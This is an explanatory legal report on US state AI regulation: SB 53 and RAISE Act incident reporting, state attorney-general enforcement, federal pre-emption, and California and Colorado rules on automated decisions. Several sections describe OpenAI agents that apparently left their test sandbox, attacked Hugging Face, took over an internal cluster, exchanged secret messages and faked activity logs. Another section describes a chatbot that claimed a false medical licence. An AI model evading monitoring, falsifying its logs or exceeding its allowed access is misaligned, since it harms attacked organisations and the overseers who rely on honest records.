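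If an agent damages a company's systems, the company therefore can't sue under either act, although it keeps any claims it has under other law. California makes one exception to the attorney general's control of enforcement. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting dangers or violations. New York left such protections out of its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

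Both states require every frontier developer to report incidents, but the laws' penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model before it had much revenue would have a legal duty to report but would not face those penalties.

### Would the Hugging Face attack be reportable?

Both laws use the same four-part definition of a "critical safety incident", and an event needs to meet only one part. Three of the parts depend on serious harm, and the July attack clearly fails two of those. One covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the other covers "loss of control of a frontier model". Both apply only if death or bodily injury results. Neither law defines loss of control. The phrase probably fits the July attack, because OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked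 another company against OpenAI's wishes, but nobody is known to have been hurt.

The part about catastrophic harm comes a little closer to applying. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision or a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The agents appear to have done both. But this part requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the known damage to Hugging Face is far below that scale.

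The remaining part concerns deception, and a model meets it if it "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", subject to two further conditions. There is a fair amount of evidence for the deception itself. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the outside evaluator METR found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks like a direct attempt to defeat monitoring. OpenAI might reply that the agents wanted to fool the test's grader, since many of them believed it would check how they had found their answers. It is unclear whether a grader counts as one of the developer's "controls".

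The first condition is that the deception occurred outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, but the statute's wording is narrower. "This behavior" most naturally refers to the deception. OpenAI designed the test to measure how well its models could hack, and switched off safety filters for that purpose. It did not design the test to see whether they would deceive the company. Some of the earlier misconduct also happened during training, so the exclusion would not obviously cover it even on KQED's reading.

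The second condition is the most uncertain. It requires the deception to have occurred "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that agents looking for test answers in a few internal datasets came nowhere near killing 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. But the condition concerns risk, so the limited harm does not settle whether it was met. Agents that can break into a company unsupervised while hiding their tracks might do far more damage in a hospital network. Fortune (2026) reports that, less than a month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI announced that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. The announcement makes the connection to catastrophic risk harder to dismiss, although it was not a finding about the July agents.

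California's officials took a firmer view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His view deserves weight because his office receives the reports, but he spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed accounts, which contain the best evidence of deception. The office's spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law does not aim to capture all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is true, but whether this incident met California's deception test remains an open question on the facts now public.

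The deadline is also uncertain. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, and a 15-day period starting then would end on 4 August. The company could argue that the period began later if staff discovered the faked logs only afterwards, while reconstructing events.

New York law imposed no duty to report because the RAISE Act was not yet in force. If the same thing happened in February 2027, the codified text, New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), would start the 72-hour reporting period once the developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. The text does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. This could matter a good deal where, as at OpenAI, one team has seen warning signs that the leaders handling an incident do not know about. The duty would also require a connection between the model and New York, which for an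 unreleased model may depend on where the developer built and ran it.

The attack could also lead to a violation outside the reporting duty. A prosecutor could compare OpenAI's published framework with what the company did after its first warnings, or examine the internal-use summaries it sent to the state. Neither route depends on whether the attack meets the definition of a critical safety incident.

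### Attempts to close the reporting gap

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed but has since asked California to strengthen it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the law to require monitoring of frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would count only conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

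The Hugging Face attack would meet that definition. The agents' takeover of a research cluster inside OpenAI probably would not, because no other organisation was involved. Yet the activity inside OpenAI was the earlier warning, and a regulator that learned only about attacks on others would often learn too late. The proposal also treats the model's unreleased status as the main problem, although the present definition of an incident already covers unreleased models, and California's official reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use.

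State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, argues that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch, and SB 53 left both out. An audit might have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, although the company's staff had seen signs of trouble and still restarted the tests.

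New York may be able to get reports of more escapes without a new statute. The RAISE Act lets the state's regulator make rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The regulator could use this power to ask for reports of serious escapes that injured nobody. Developers would probably object that a rule cannot extend a duty that the legislature defined so carefully, but their case would be weaker if the rule created a separate report instead of changing the definition.

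How California applies its definition may influence New York, which uses the same words. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues more generally that California's choices in implementing SB 53 matter for AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### Complaints and enforcement

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 in connection with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it was complying. Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek penalties under the law, and his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune. Outsiders can compare a company's published framework with its public conduct, but they cannot see the confidential reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing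 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August. At the end of September, his office announced a subpoena to OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) also reports an accusation that the company obstructed state investigations.

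Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI for public nuisance, which concerns harm to the community at large, and for deceptive statements about safety. Neither claim requires the state to show that the attack met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

### New York's AI unit

New York is preparing to enforce its law, which has not yet taken effect. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026) places the unit in her office's Economic Justice Division and lists data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety among its subjects. The unit will enforce state AI laws, investigate potential harms and help develop policy, according to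 StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reports that its work will include the RAISE Act from January 2027 and new protections for children who use chatbots from June 2027.

Creating a unit gives the attorney general dedicated staff but no new legal powers. The unit can investigate under the office's existing authority and prepare suits for RAISE Act penalties. It cannot license models or approve tests in advance.

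The attorney general's AI unit will also depend on another agency for much of its information. Developers must send their incident reports to the Department of Financial Services, whose Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) has already opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The act requires DIGIT to consider passing reports to the attorney general but does not require it to pass on every one. If the two offices don't cooperate well, the lawyers who can seek penalties for a missing or misleading report may not see the evidence.

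### The dispute over pre-emption

The federal government could still displace both laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for recommendations on a national law that would override conflicting state rules. Pre-emption has to come from Congress, an agency with the necessary legal authority, or a court that finds a conflict with federal law, because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

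The administration argues that 50 sets of rules would make compliance difficult, especially for start-ups, and that some states are in effect regulating business outside their borders. The start-up argument is weak against these two laws because their heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The burden of different rules is also modest so far. A developer can prepare one report within 72 hours and send it to both states.

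But AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a law on frontier developers, and later laws may differ more. The argument about borders is stronger against California's act, which has no express territorial limit. There is also a good case for national rules that has little to do with reducing burdens. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, opposed SB 1047 and still thinks a federal AI safety institute would be the better regulator.

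State attorneys general have resisted pre-emption by agencies as well as by Congress. In December 2025, California Attorney General Bonta joined 23 others in opposing an inquiry by the Federal Communications Commission, which had suggested it might use its own authority to override state AI laws. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes the inquiry as part of a wider federal attempt to limit states' ability to protect their residents. The attorneys general can defend their position more easily while there is no comprehensive federal AI law to replace the state ones.

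Under their current laws, New York and California may each accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer could then follow one set of reporting rules, and the state could still punish a failure to meet them. California's SB 53 leaves less room for local rules, overriding those that cities and counties have adopted on the same subject since the start of 2025.

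Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills. A federal law that only blocked state regulation now looks unlikely. A bargain that combined pre-emption with strong federal duties is more plausible, though the two sides would have to agree on how strong those duties should be. Both state laws still face risks from the courts and federal agencies, but they remain law for now.

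### Firms that only deploy agents

Neither act gives the shop with a refund agent any new duties. The RAISE Act does not regulate deployers as a separate class, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out, and neither does SB 53. Both acts use "deploy" to mean making a model available to a third party, and the duties attached to deployment fall on the developer. A shop that fine-tunes a frontier model for its own use does not normally become a frontier developer, because its own computing falls far short of 10²⁶ operations.

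The definition of deception also leaves out deployers because it covers only models that deceive their developers. If the refund agent falsified its records to hide wrongful refusals from the shop's staff, that alone would not be a critical safety incident in either state. It might be one if the agent also deceived the model's developer and showed an increased catastrophic risk, but a refund agent is unlikely to do that.

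A developer may still have to report an incident that happens at a customer's business. For example, the duty could apply if a hospital lost control of an agent built on the developer's frontier model and a patient was injured as a result. Neither act requires the hospital to tell the developer, however, so the developer might not know about the incident. Developers can try to solve this by requiring customers, by contract, to notify them of incidents.

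The laws do not require even developers to keep an audit log of each agent's actions, have a human review individual decisions or provide a way to shut an agent down. The records they require are mostly documents about risk. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) contains one explicit retention rule, which requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the missing information for five years. These duties do not apply to a powerful agent built on a model below the computing threshold, although California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the threshold. Deployers' obligations come from other laws, including consumer protection law and California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions.

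## Attorneys general using consumer protection and licensing law

State officials in the United States have used existing laws to impose oversight duties on AI companies. Attorneys general use consumer protection and privacy statutes, professional licensing laws (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026), and advertising laws (PYMNTS, *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws*, 2026). Texas used its consumer protection statute against a company whose software drafts clinical notes, and Massachusetts used its own against a lender that scored loan applicants. Pennsylvania is using a medical licensing law against a chatbot company. None of those systems was an agent. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI concerns agents, but it has not yet produced any duties.

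### Texas and Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals a product that summarises patients' care and drafts notes for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, where a hallucination is incorrect or misleading output. The Texas attorney general found this figure "likely inaccurate" and alleged that it may have violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

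The figure matters because a hospital could use it to decide how carefully staff should check the summaries. If the advertised rate applied to summaries, a hospital that produces 200,000 a year would expect fewer than two severe errors, and it might let doctors sign them after a quick look. At one severe error per 1,000 summaries, there would be 200. A buyer would also need to know whether Pieces was counting errors per summary or per sentence, and which errors it classed as severe.

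In late August 2024, the state asked a district court to approve the settlement, called an assurance of voluntary compliance (Holland & Knight, 2024). Pieces paid no civil penalty, although the Act allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). For five years, it must explain in its marketing what its accuracy metrics mean, or have an outside auditor substantiate them. It must also give customers documentation about harmful uses of its products. These duties mostly concern what Pieces tells hospitals, and do not require it to keep an audit log or have a clinician check each note.

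In a statement quoted by Alder, the editor of *The HIPAA Journal*, Pieces said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the assurance, which "makes no mention of the safety of Pieces products". Only the assurance binds the company, so its terms are a better guide for other firms than the press release.

### Massachusetts and Earnest

The Massachusetts settlement covers much more of how a company runs its systems. Earnest Operations makes and refinances student loans and used algorithmic models to score applicants. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

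The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that Earnest violated the state's consumer protection act and the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the document, Earnest's refinancing model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college until September 2017, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and a fixed rule automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card until June 2023. Earnest also allegedly sent some applicants the wrong reasons for rejection, partly because staff had to choose from a drop-down menu that left out some of the real ones.

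It also alleged that Earnest's failure to test its models for unequal effects, alone or together with its weak policies, was unfair or deceptive. One company policy required staff to certify in writing that any new lending criterion was fair, but the compliance officer never received a certificate. Treating a missing safeguard as a breach by itself goes beyond the usual reading of consumer law. No court ruled on this theory, because Earnest settled while denying that it had broken any law.

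| Area | What Earnest must do |
| --- | --- |
| Testing | Test scoring models and automatic rejection rules for fair lending every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible employee complaint |
| Records | Keep an inventory of models, with their training data, parameters, dates of use and test results; document lending decisions and keep the documents for four years; store each application's inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used it and the outcome |
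| Governance | Maintain written policies and review governance practices yearly; appoint an oversight team with a chair, and a person responsible for the rejection rules; let employees report bias without repercussions |
| Human decisions | Train underwriters, check their decisions yearly and control how they override scores or prices |
| Explanations | Use interpretable models and check that the reasons in every rejection notice are specific and accurate |
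| Banned practices | Stop using college default rates and school rank, stop automatically rejecting applicants without green cards, and never ask applicants for access to their social media accounts |
| Reporting | Review compliance within 180 days, correct any faults within another 90 and report to the attorney general within another 60; then report annually for three years and supply raw data on request |

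None of this requires a person to approve each loan. The duties on human decisions are meant to limit underwriters' discretion. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could in practice overrule the model on both approvals and prices. Earnest had no written policy for these exceptions and did not routinely record them, and applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results. The state also alleged that Earnest had built a later model partly to replicate these decisions.

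Earnest's models were not agents, because they scored applications and did not act through tools. But the assurance covers any "algorithmic program or tool" that Earnest uses for automated decisions on loans, which would include an agent that made those decisions. The required records would supply much of that agent's audit log, though they would not have to show who authorized it to act.

The attorney general's office can enforce the terms in the Superior Court, but if it believes Earnest is breaching them, it must first notify the company and allow ten days for a response. Earnest has waived any right to challenge the assurance's validity. The reporting duties end after about four years, but most of the other duties have no end date. One of these requires Earnest's governance to reflect "applicable guidance and best practices" for AI, so advice that other lenders may ignore is partly binding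 on Earnest.

### Pennsylvania and Character.AI

Pennsylvania's licensing authority, not its attorney general, brought the state's case against Character Technologies. The Department of State and its medical board sued on 1 May 2026. The company runs Character.AI, where people talk to chatbot characters, often created by other users.

According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression, asked whether he wanted to book an assessment and said it could assess whether medication might help. When he asked, it claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence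 number. By mid-April, the character had about 45,500 user interactions.

The state relies on its Medical Practice Act, which bans people without a medical licence from practising medicine or presenting themselves as authorised to do so. The Act suits this kind of case because the state does not have to show that anyone was injured. If the court finds unlawful practice, it must issue an injunction. The petition asks the court to order the unlawful practice to stop and does not seek money. According to Governor Josh Shapiro's administration, the state also wants a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

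Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* quotes the company's reply that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers. This reply would be a more natural defence to a deception claim, where a court asks what a reasonable user would believe. Under the licensing law, the company's better argument may be that a character's invented biography is not the company's claim to be a doctor, though the state will answer that the company's software produced the false licence number.

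The petition does not ask the court to order testing, record-keeping or human review. An injunction would still be hard to obey without some monitoring, because users have created more than 18 million characters and Character Technologies would have to find those that claim to be doctors. A simple order to stop would leave the company to work out how to comply, whereas Massachusetts prescribed the method in detail.

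The petition describes only conversation, so this is a chatbot case. If an agent on the service had arranged a prescription, the state could have argued that it was practising medicine as well as claiming to be qualified.

### California's suit over OpenAI's agents

On 16 November 2026, California sued over the summer's escapes, filing in San Francisco Superior Court. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and cites the July incident, which it says involved about 700 agents. The state wants an injunction and $2,500 for each proven violation.

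The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Counting one per agent would bring it to $1.75 million, while counting each of the 17,600 hacking actions that Hugging Face identified would bring it to $44 million. Either sum is modest for a company of OpenAI's size, so the injunction could matter more. A court could order OpenAI to monitor test agents continuously and to stop a test if an agent reaches the internet.

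The California Attorney General's Office argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This argument helps California with a problem Alabama also faces, since no consumer had bought the model behind the attack. But no court has accepted it yet.

Other state suits against OpenAI concern different conduct. Arizona sued over the company's claims that ChatGPT is safe, as the Arizona Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. No state appears to have sued yet over a commercial agent that mishandled a customer's order, refund or money.

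### The December 2025 letter

Attorneys general have also asked for oversight measures without suing. On 9 December 2025, 42 state attorneys general (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" from their AI products. Sycophantic outputs flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth. The letter defines delusional outputs as false or likely to mislead, which is broad enough to include a wrong answer about a refund. The signatories were mainly worried about much more serious harms, including suicides and sexual conversations with children.

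They listed sixteen changes, which cover:

- safety tests before release, with published results, and procedures for recalling a product whose dangerous outputs the company cannot stop;
- public incident logs, published response times, and direct notice to users who may have received harmful outputs;
- named executives responsible for safety, a separation between safety decisions and revenue, training for the people who rate a model's answers, and protection for employees who raise concerns;
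- independent audits that regulators can review, child-safety assessments, freedom for outside researchers to test models and publish their findings, and disclosure of datasets and likely sources of bias;
- permanent on-screen warnings, policies against manipulative design, limits on what chatbots say to children, and a protocol for alerting parents, police or mental health professionals.

The companies had until 16 January 2026 to confirm that they would make these changes. The attorneys general also wanted them to arrange meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey, according to *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

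Missing the deadline did not itself break any law. Attorneys general enforce statutes but generally can't create safety standards by letter, and the wording reflects this. The signatories write that the companies "should" make the changes and that failing to adopt adequate safeguards "may violate" state laws, and they "respectfully urge" action.

The letter cited laws that include duties to warn users of risks and to avoid selling defective products, and bans on deceptive practices and unlicensed mental health advice. Less than five months later, Pennsylvania's Department of State sued Character Technologies over the chatbot psychiatrist.

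### From a false refund answer to an injunction

A deployer could acquire oversight duties in the same way. Suppose a shop in Texas makes the Christmas error and leaves its refund agent on the old 30-day limit. Over seven weeks, the agent tells 1,200 buyers of broken $40 kettles that they have no right to a refund and closes their claims.

The false answer is enough for a deception case, since customers would probably believe the shop and give up. The closed claims may also support an unfairness case, because the buyers have lost a total of $48,000.

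After several complaints, the attorney general issues a civil investigative demand for the chat transcripts, every version of the policy and the name of whoever was checking the agent. The records show that staff noticed a jump in complaints in the second week but did nothing for another five weeks. The shop replies that another company built the agent and that nobody meant to mislead anyone. Neither point defeats the claim, although the shop may recover some of its losses from the supplier.

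If each false answer counts as a separate violation, the maximum penalty at $10,000 per violation is $12 million. A court would probably award far less, but a shop that owes $48,000 in refunds has a strong reason to settle. The attorney general first asks for refunds and an injunction against misstating customers' rights. Because the cause was an outdated policy that nobody caught, the office also wants the shop to test the agent before every policy change, record which policy it applied to each claim and have a manager review a sample of refusals every month. The shop agrees, and a judge approves the order.

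The following November, the shop changes its policy again and staff forget the test. The agent happens to give correct answers and no customer loses anything. The shop has still breached the order, although the same lapse would not have broken consumer law before the settlement.

### The fair-notice objection

Settlements like these can become rules in practice without any legislature passing them. *No AI Law?* (Metrey, 2025) describes the Earnest settlement as a roadmap for what regulators expect of automated lending. Lawyers for other lenders may advise them to copy the terms, even though those lenders had no part in the negotiations and no judge tested the state's theory. Earnest signed to avoid "the uncertainty of litigation", so the settlement is poor evidence of what the law requires.

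A settlement can also include duties that do not match any alleged wrong. Earnest promised never to ask applicants for access to their social media accounts, although the allegations in the assurance don't mention social media. Pieces raised a related complaint about notice, pointing out that the industry had no common system for classifying the severity of hallucinations in summaries of hospital care.

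Supporters reply that legislatures wrote these laws in general terms to cover new methods. Brown argues in *No AI Law, No Problem* that licensing and consumer laws probably apply to AI tools as they do to people. In *CFA Applauds Pennsylvania for Enforcing Their Unlawful Practice of Medicine Laws* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America similarly calls on governments to enforce their laws whatever technology is used to break them. If these laws did not cover AI, a business could escape a ban on false licence claims by having a chatbot make them.

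The reply is convincing about what the laws prohibit. Pieces could know without an industry standard that it must not advertise a misleading error rate, particularly one it had chosen to publish, and Earnest could know without an AI statute that lenders may not discriminate by race.

The Earnest settlement is much less convincing as evidence of how other lenders must comply. No general ban on unfair practices requires a lender to appoint an algorithmic oversight team or keep an inventory of its models. Those terms bind Earnest because it agreed to them. Another lender may use different safeguards and, if a state sues, argue that they were good enough. But few companies will want to pay to litigate that question when they can copy safeguards that one attorney general has already accepted.

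## California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions

From 1 January 2027, California and Colorado will both regulate automated decisions about people's jobs, homes, loans, education and health care. Unlike a settlement, these rules bind every business that meets their definitions. An AI agent that rejects a job applicant can fall under both states' rules, although neither set mentions agents. A business can avoid California's rules on automated decisions by having a qualified person properly review each decision, but Colorado's law can still apply when a person decides with a machine's help.

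### What California regulates

California's rules are regulations under the state's main privacy statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act. They cover computer systems that use personal information to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking", as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

The definition does not mention AI. The California Privacy Protection Agency removed the term after Governor Gavin Newsom and industry groups urged it not to overregulate, according to StateScoop. One commenter feared that companies would then claim an exemption by calling their algorithms AI. The agency disagreed, because the definition covers any technology that replaces human decision-making in this way. The rules therefore neither exempt agents built on language models nor impose special duties on them.

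The rules apply only to "significant decisions", which provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or health care. They also apply only to businesses that the privacy statute covers. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business is covered if it reaches about $28 million in annual revenue, handles personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

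A business must notify people when or before it collects the information it plans to use. The notice must explain which kinds of information affect the output, what part any human plays, and how to use the rights to access and opt out. Afterwards, a person can ask how the system processed their information, what output it produced, and how the business used that output. For example, a rejected job applicant could learn that an agent had scored her 62 out of 100.

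The business must also offer people either a way to opt out of the automated process or an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. An employer need not offer either in hiring if it uses the technology solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An agent that scores driving experience for a driving job might qualify for this exception, but probably not if it also predicts how little pay an applicant would accept, because that is not a measure of ability.

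The same regulations require a business to assess privacy risks before it starts using this technology for a significant decision. That duty began on 1 January 2026, a year before the duties on notice, access and opt-out. The business has until the end of 2027 to assess uses that were already under way. Both the privacy agency and the attorney general can enforce the rules. An applicant who never received a notice can complain to them but cannot sue under the privacy statute, which allows private suits only over certain data breaches.

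### The test for human involvement

A technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making if the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. The regulations define human involvement by three requirements, all of which the reviewer must meet.

The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output. For example, a recruiter who sees a score of 62 needs to know what it measures and what tends to distort it. If she doesn't know that the agent marks down any applicant with a gap in employment, she cannot tell a weak applicant from one who spent two years caring for a parent.

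The reviewer must then review and analyse the output along with any other relevant information. The regulations set no minimum time for this, so businesses and regulators will probably disagree about how much is enough. In hiring, the other information would normally include at least the application. Agents complicate this review because they can write a persuasive explanation to go with the score. A recruiter who reads only that explanation still has no information about the applicant that is independent of the agent's output.

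Finally, the recruiter must have authority to make or change the decision based on her analysis. A recruiter who needs a director's permission to depart from the score does not have that authority. The case is harder if she formally has the authority but her manager reprimands her whenever she uses it. The employer could point to her job description, but a regulator could reasonably ask how often anyone in her position had changed a result.

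If the reviewer meets all three requirements, the system is not automated decision-making technology under the regulations, and the duties of notice, access and opt-out do not apply. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describes this as a carve-out for decisions with human involvement. The carve-out gives businesses a reason to pay for proper review. But if a reviewer reads an applicant's file and still defers to a bad score, the applicant may never learn that there was a score. The definition covers the reviewer's knowledge, actions and authority, but does not require evidence that reviewers catch errors.

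### Three ways to screen job applicants

Suppose a retail chain with $60 million in revenue receives 500 applications for warehouse jobs. Its agent reads each application, checks licences against public registers, scores the applicant and recommends 40 people for interview. The other 460 receive a rejection.

In the first version, the agent sends the invitations and rejections itself. This is clearly automated decision-making under California's rules, so the chain must give applicants notice and access and carry out a risk assessment. It must also offer an opt-out or an appeal unless it qualifies for the hiring exception.

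In the second version, a recruiter sees each score with an "approve" button and clears all 460 rejections in an hour, or about eight seconds per person. She may understand the scores and have full authority to change them, but she has not analysed anything else, so the chain has the same duties as if she were not involved.

In the third version, a trained recruiter opens every application, compares it with the score and decides for herself. The rules on automated decisions then do not cover the system, although the chain might still need a risk assessment for another reason, such as handling sensitive information. Reviewing the 460 rejections at five minutes each would take about 38 hours. A chain that qualifies for the hiring exception may decide the review is not worth the money, because it already has no duty to offer an opt-out or an appeal.

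An employer could easily get the third version wrong by trying to save time and reviewing only the 40 applicants the agent recommended. No human would then be involved in the 460 rejections, which are the decisions that matter most under the rules.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. The legislature moved the law's start date from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new law drops the old one's requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments, as well as its duty of reasonable care.

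The Act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January, but its start date does not depend on his finishing them, although Davis Polk writes that it does. A pending lawsuit by the AI developer xAI could still delay the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

Colorado's replacement law is narrower than the 2024 law but broader than California's rules in several ways. It has no revenue threshold. Its "consequential decisions" include those about insurance and essential government services, and prices or terms bad enough to effectively deny someone access. However, it treats insurers covered by a separate Colorado law on algorithms as already complying in their insurance business, and it exempts most health-care providers except when they make employment decisions.

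Colorado's law applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The law can still apply when a human makes the decision. The retail chain's first two versions are therefore covered, and the third may be too.

| How the chain screens applicants | California | Colorado |
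| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent decides alone | Notice, access and a risk assessment; an opt-out or appeal unless the hiring exception applies | Notice, an explanation of each rejection, a route to correct personal data, human review where commercially reasonable, and records |
| A recruiter clicks "approve" | The same duties | The same duties |
| A recruiter reviews each file | None of the duties specific to automated decisions | The same duties, unless the agent's output did not materially influence the decision |

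The attorney general's rules partly determine how an employer could prove the exception in the last row. His office issued a first draft in August and an interim draft on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. According to Crenshaw, the October draft presumes that a system's output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. A business can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

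Crenshaw argues that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and penalises accurate tools. He has a point. If an applicant lacks the forklift licence the job requires, both the agent and the recruiter should reject her, and their agreement does not show that one influenced the other. But the employer can prove what happened much more easily than the state can. It could have recruiters write down their own view before they see the score. Doing this for every file would produce good evidence, but it would also use up most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

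An employer can also stay outside Colorado's law by limiting what the tool does. The Act excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. An agent that summarised the 500 applications without scoring or ranking them would probably be excluded, even though an applicant could be rejected because the summary omitted her best qualification.

The Act also excludes general chatbots, but only if nobody intends to use them for consequential decisions and their terms of use prohibit such use. If a recruiter pastes job applications into such a chatbot and asks it to rank them, the exclusion probably no longer protects the employer. The chatbot's developer would still have no duty to supply documentation for that use, because it never marketed the product for hiring.

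### Explanations and appeals in Colorado

A Colorado deployer can give notice before a decision by posting it prominently where consumers will see it. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must also describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, and explain how to obtain more information, correct personal data and request human review. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives a hiring example in which an employer's system picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview, and the employer must give this information to all 77 others.

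The August draft would also require a deployer to name every source of personal data if the consumer asks. Crenshaw reports that the October draft kept this requirement, and calls it unworkable for businesses with complicated supply chains. An agent that searches the web may consult different sites for each applicant, and the retail chain could not name them afterwards unless the agent had recorded them. The Act itself requires deployers to keep records for three years, but only those reasonably necessary to show compliance, so a rule on sources could in practice require a fairly detailed log.

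A rejected applicant can then ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision;
- have training for the review;
- consider relevant and available primary evidence, without defaulting to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind it.

Colorado's review requirement resembles California's test for human involvement, but a Colorado deployer has to offer the review after the decision, even if a person took part in making it. The August draft would require an answer within 45 days and, whenever feasible, a reviewer other than the original decision-maker. It would also bar automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review, so a deployer could not satisfy an applicant's request by having a second agent check the first.

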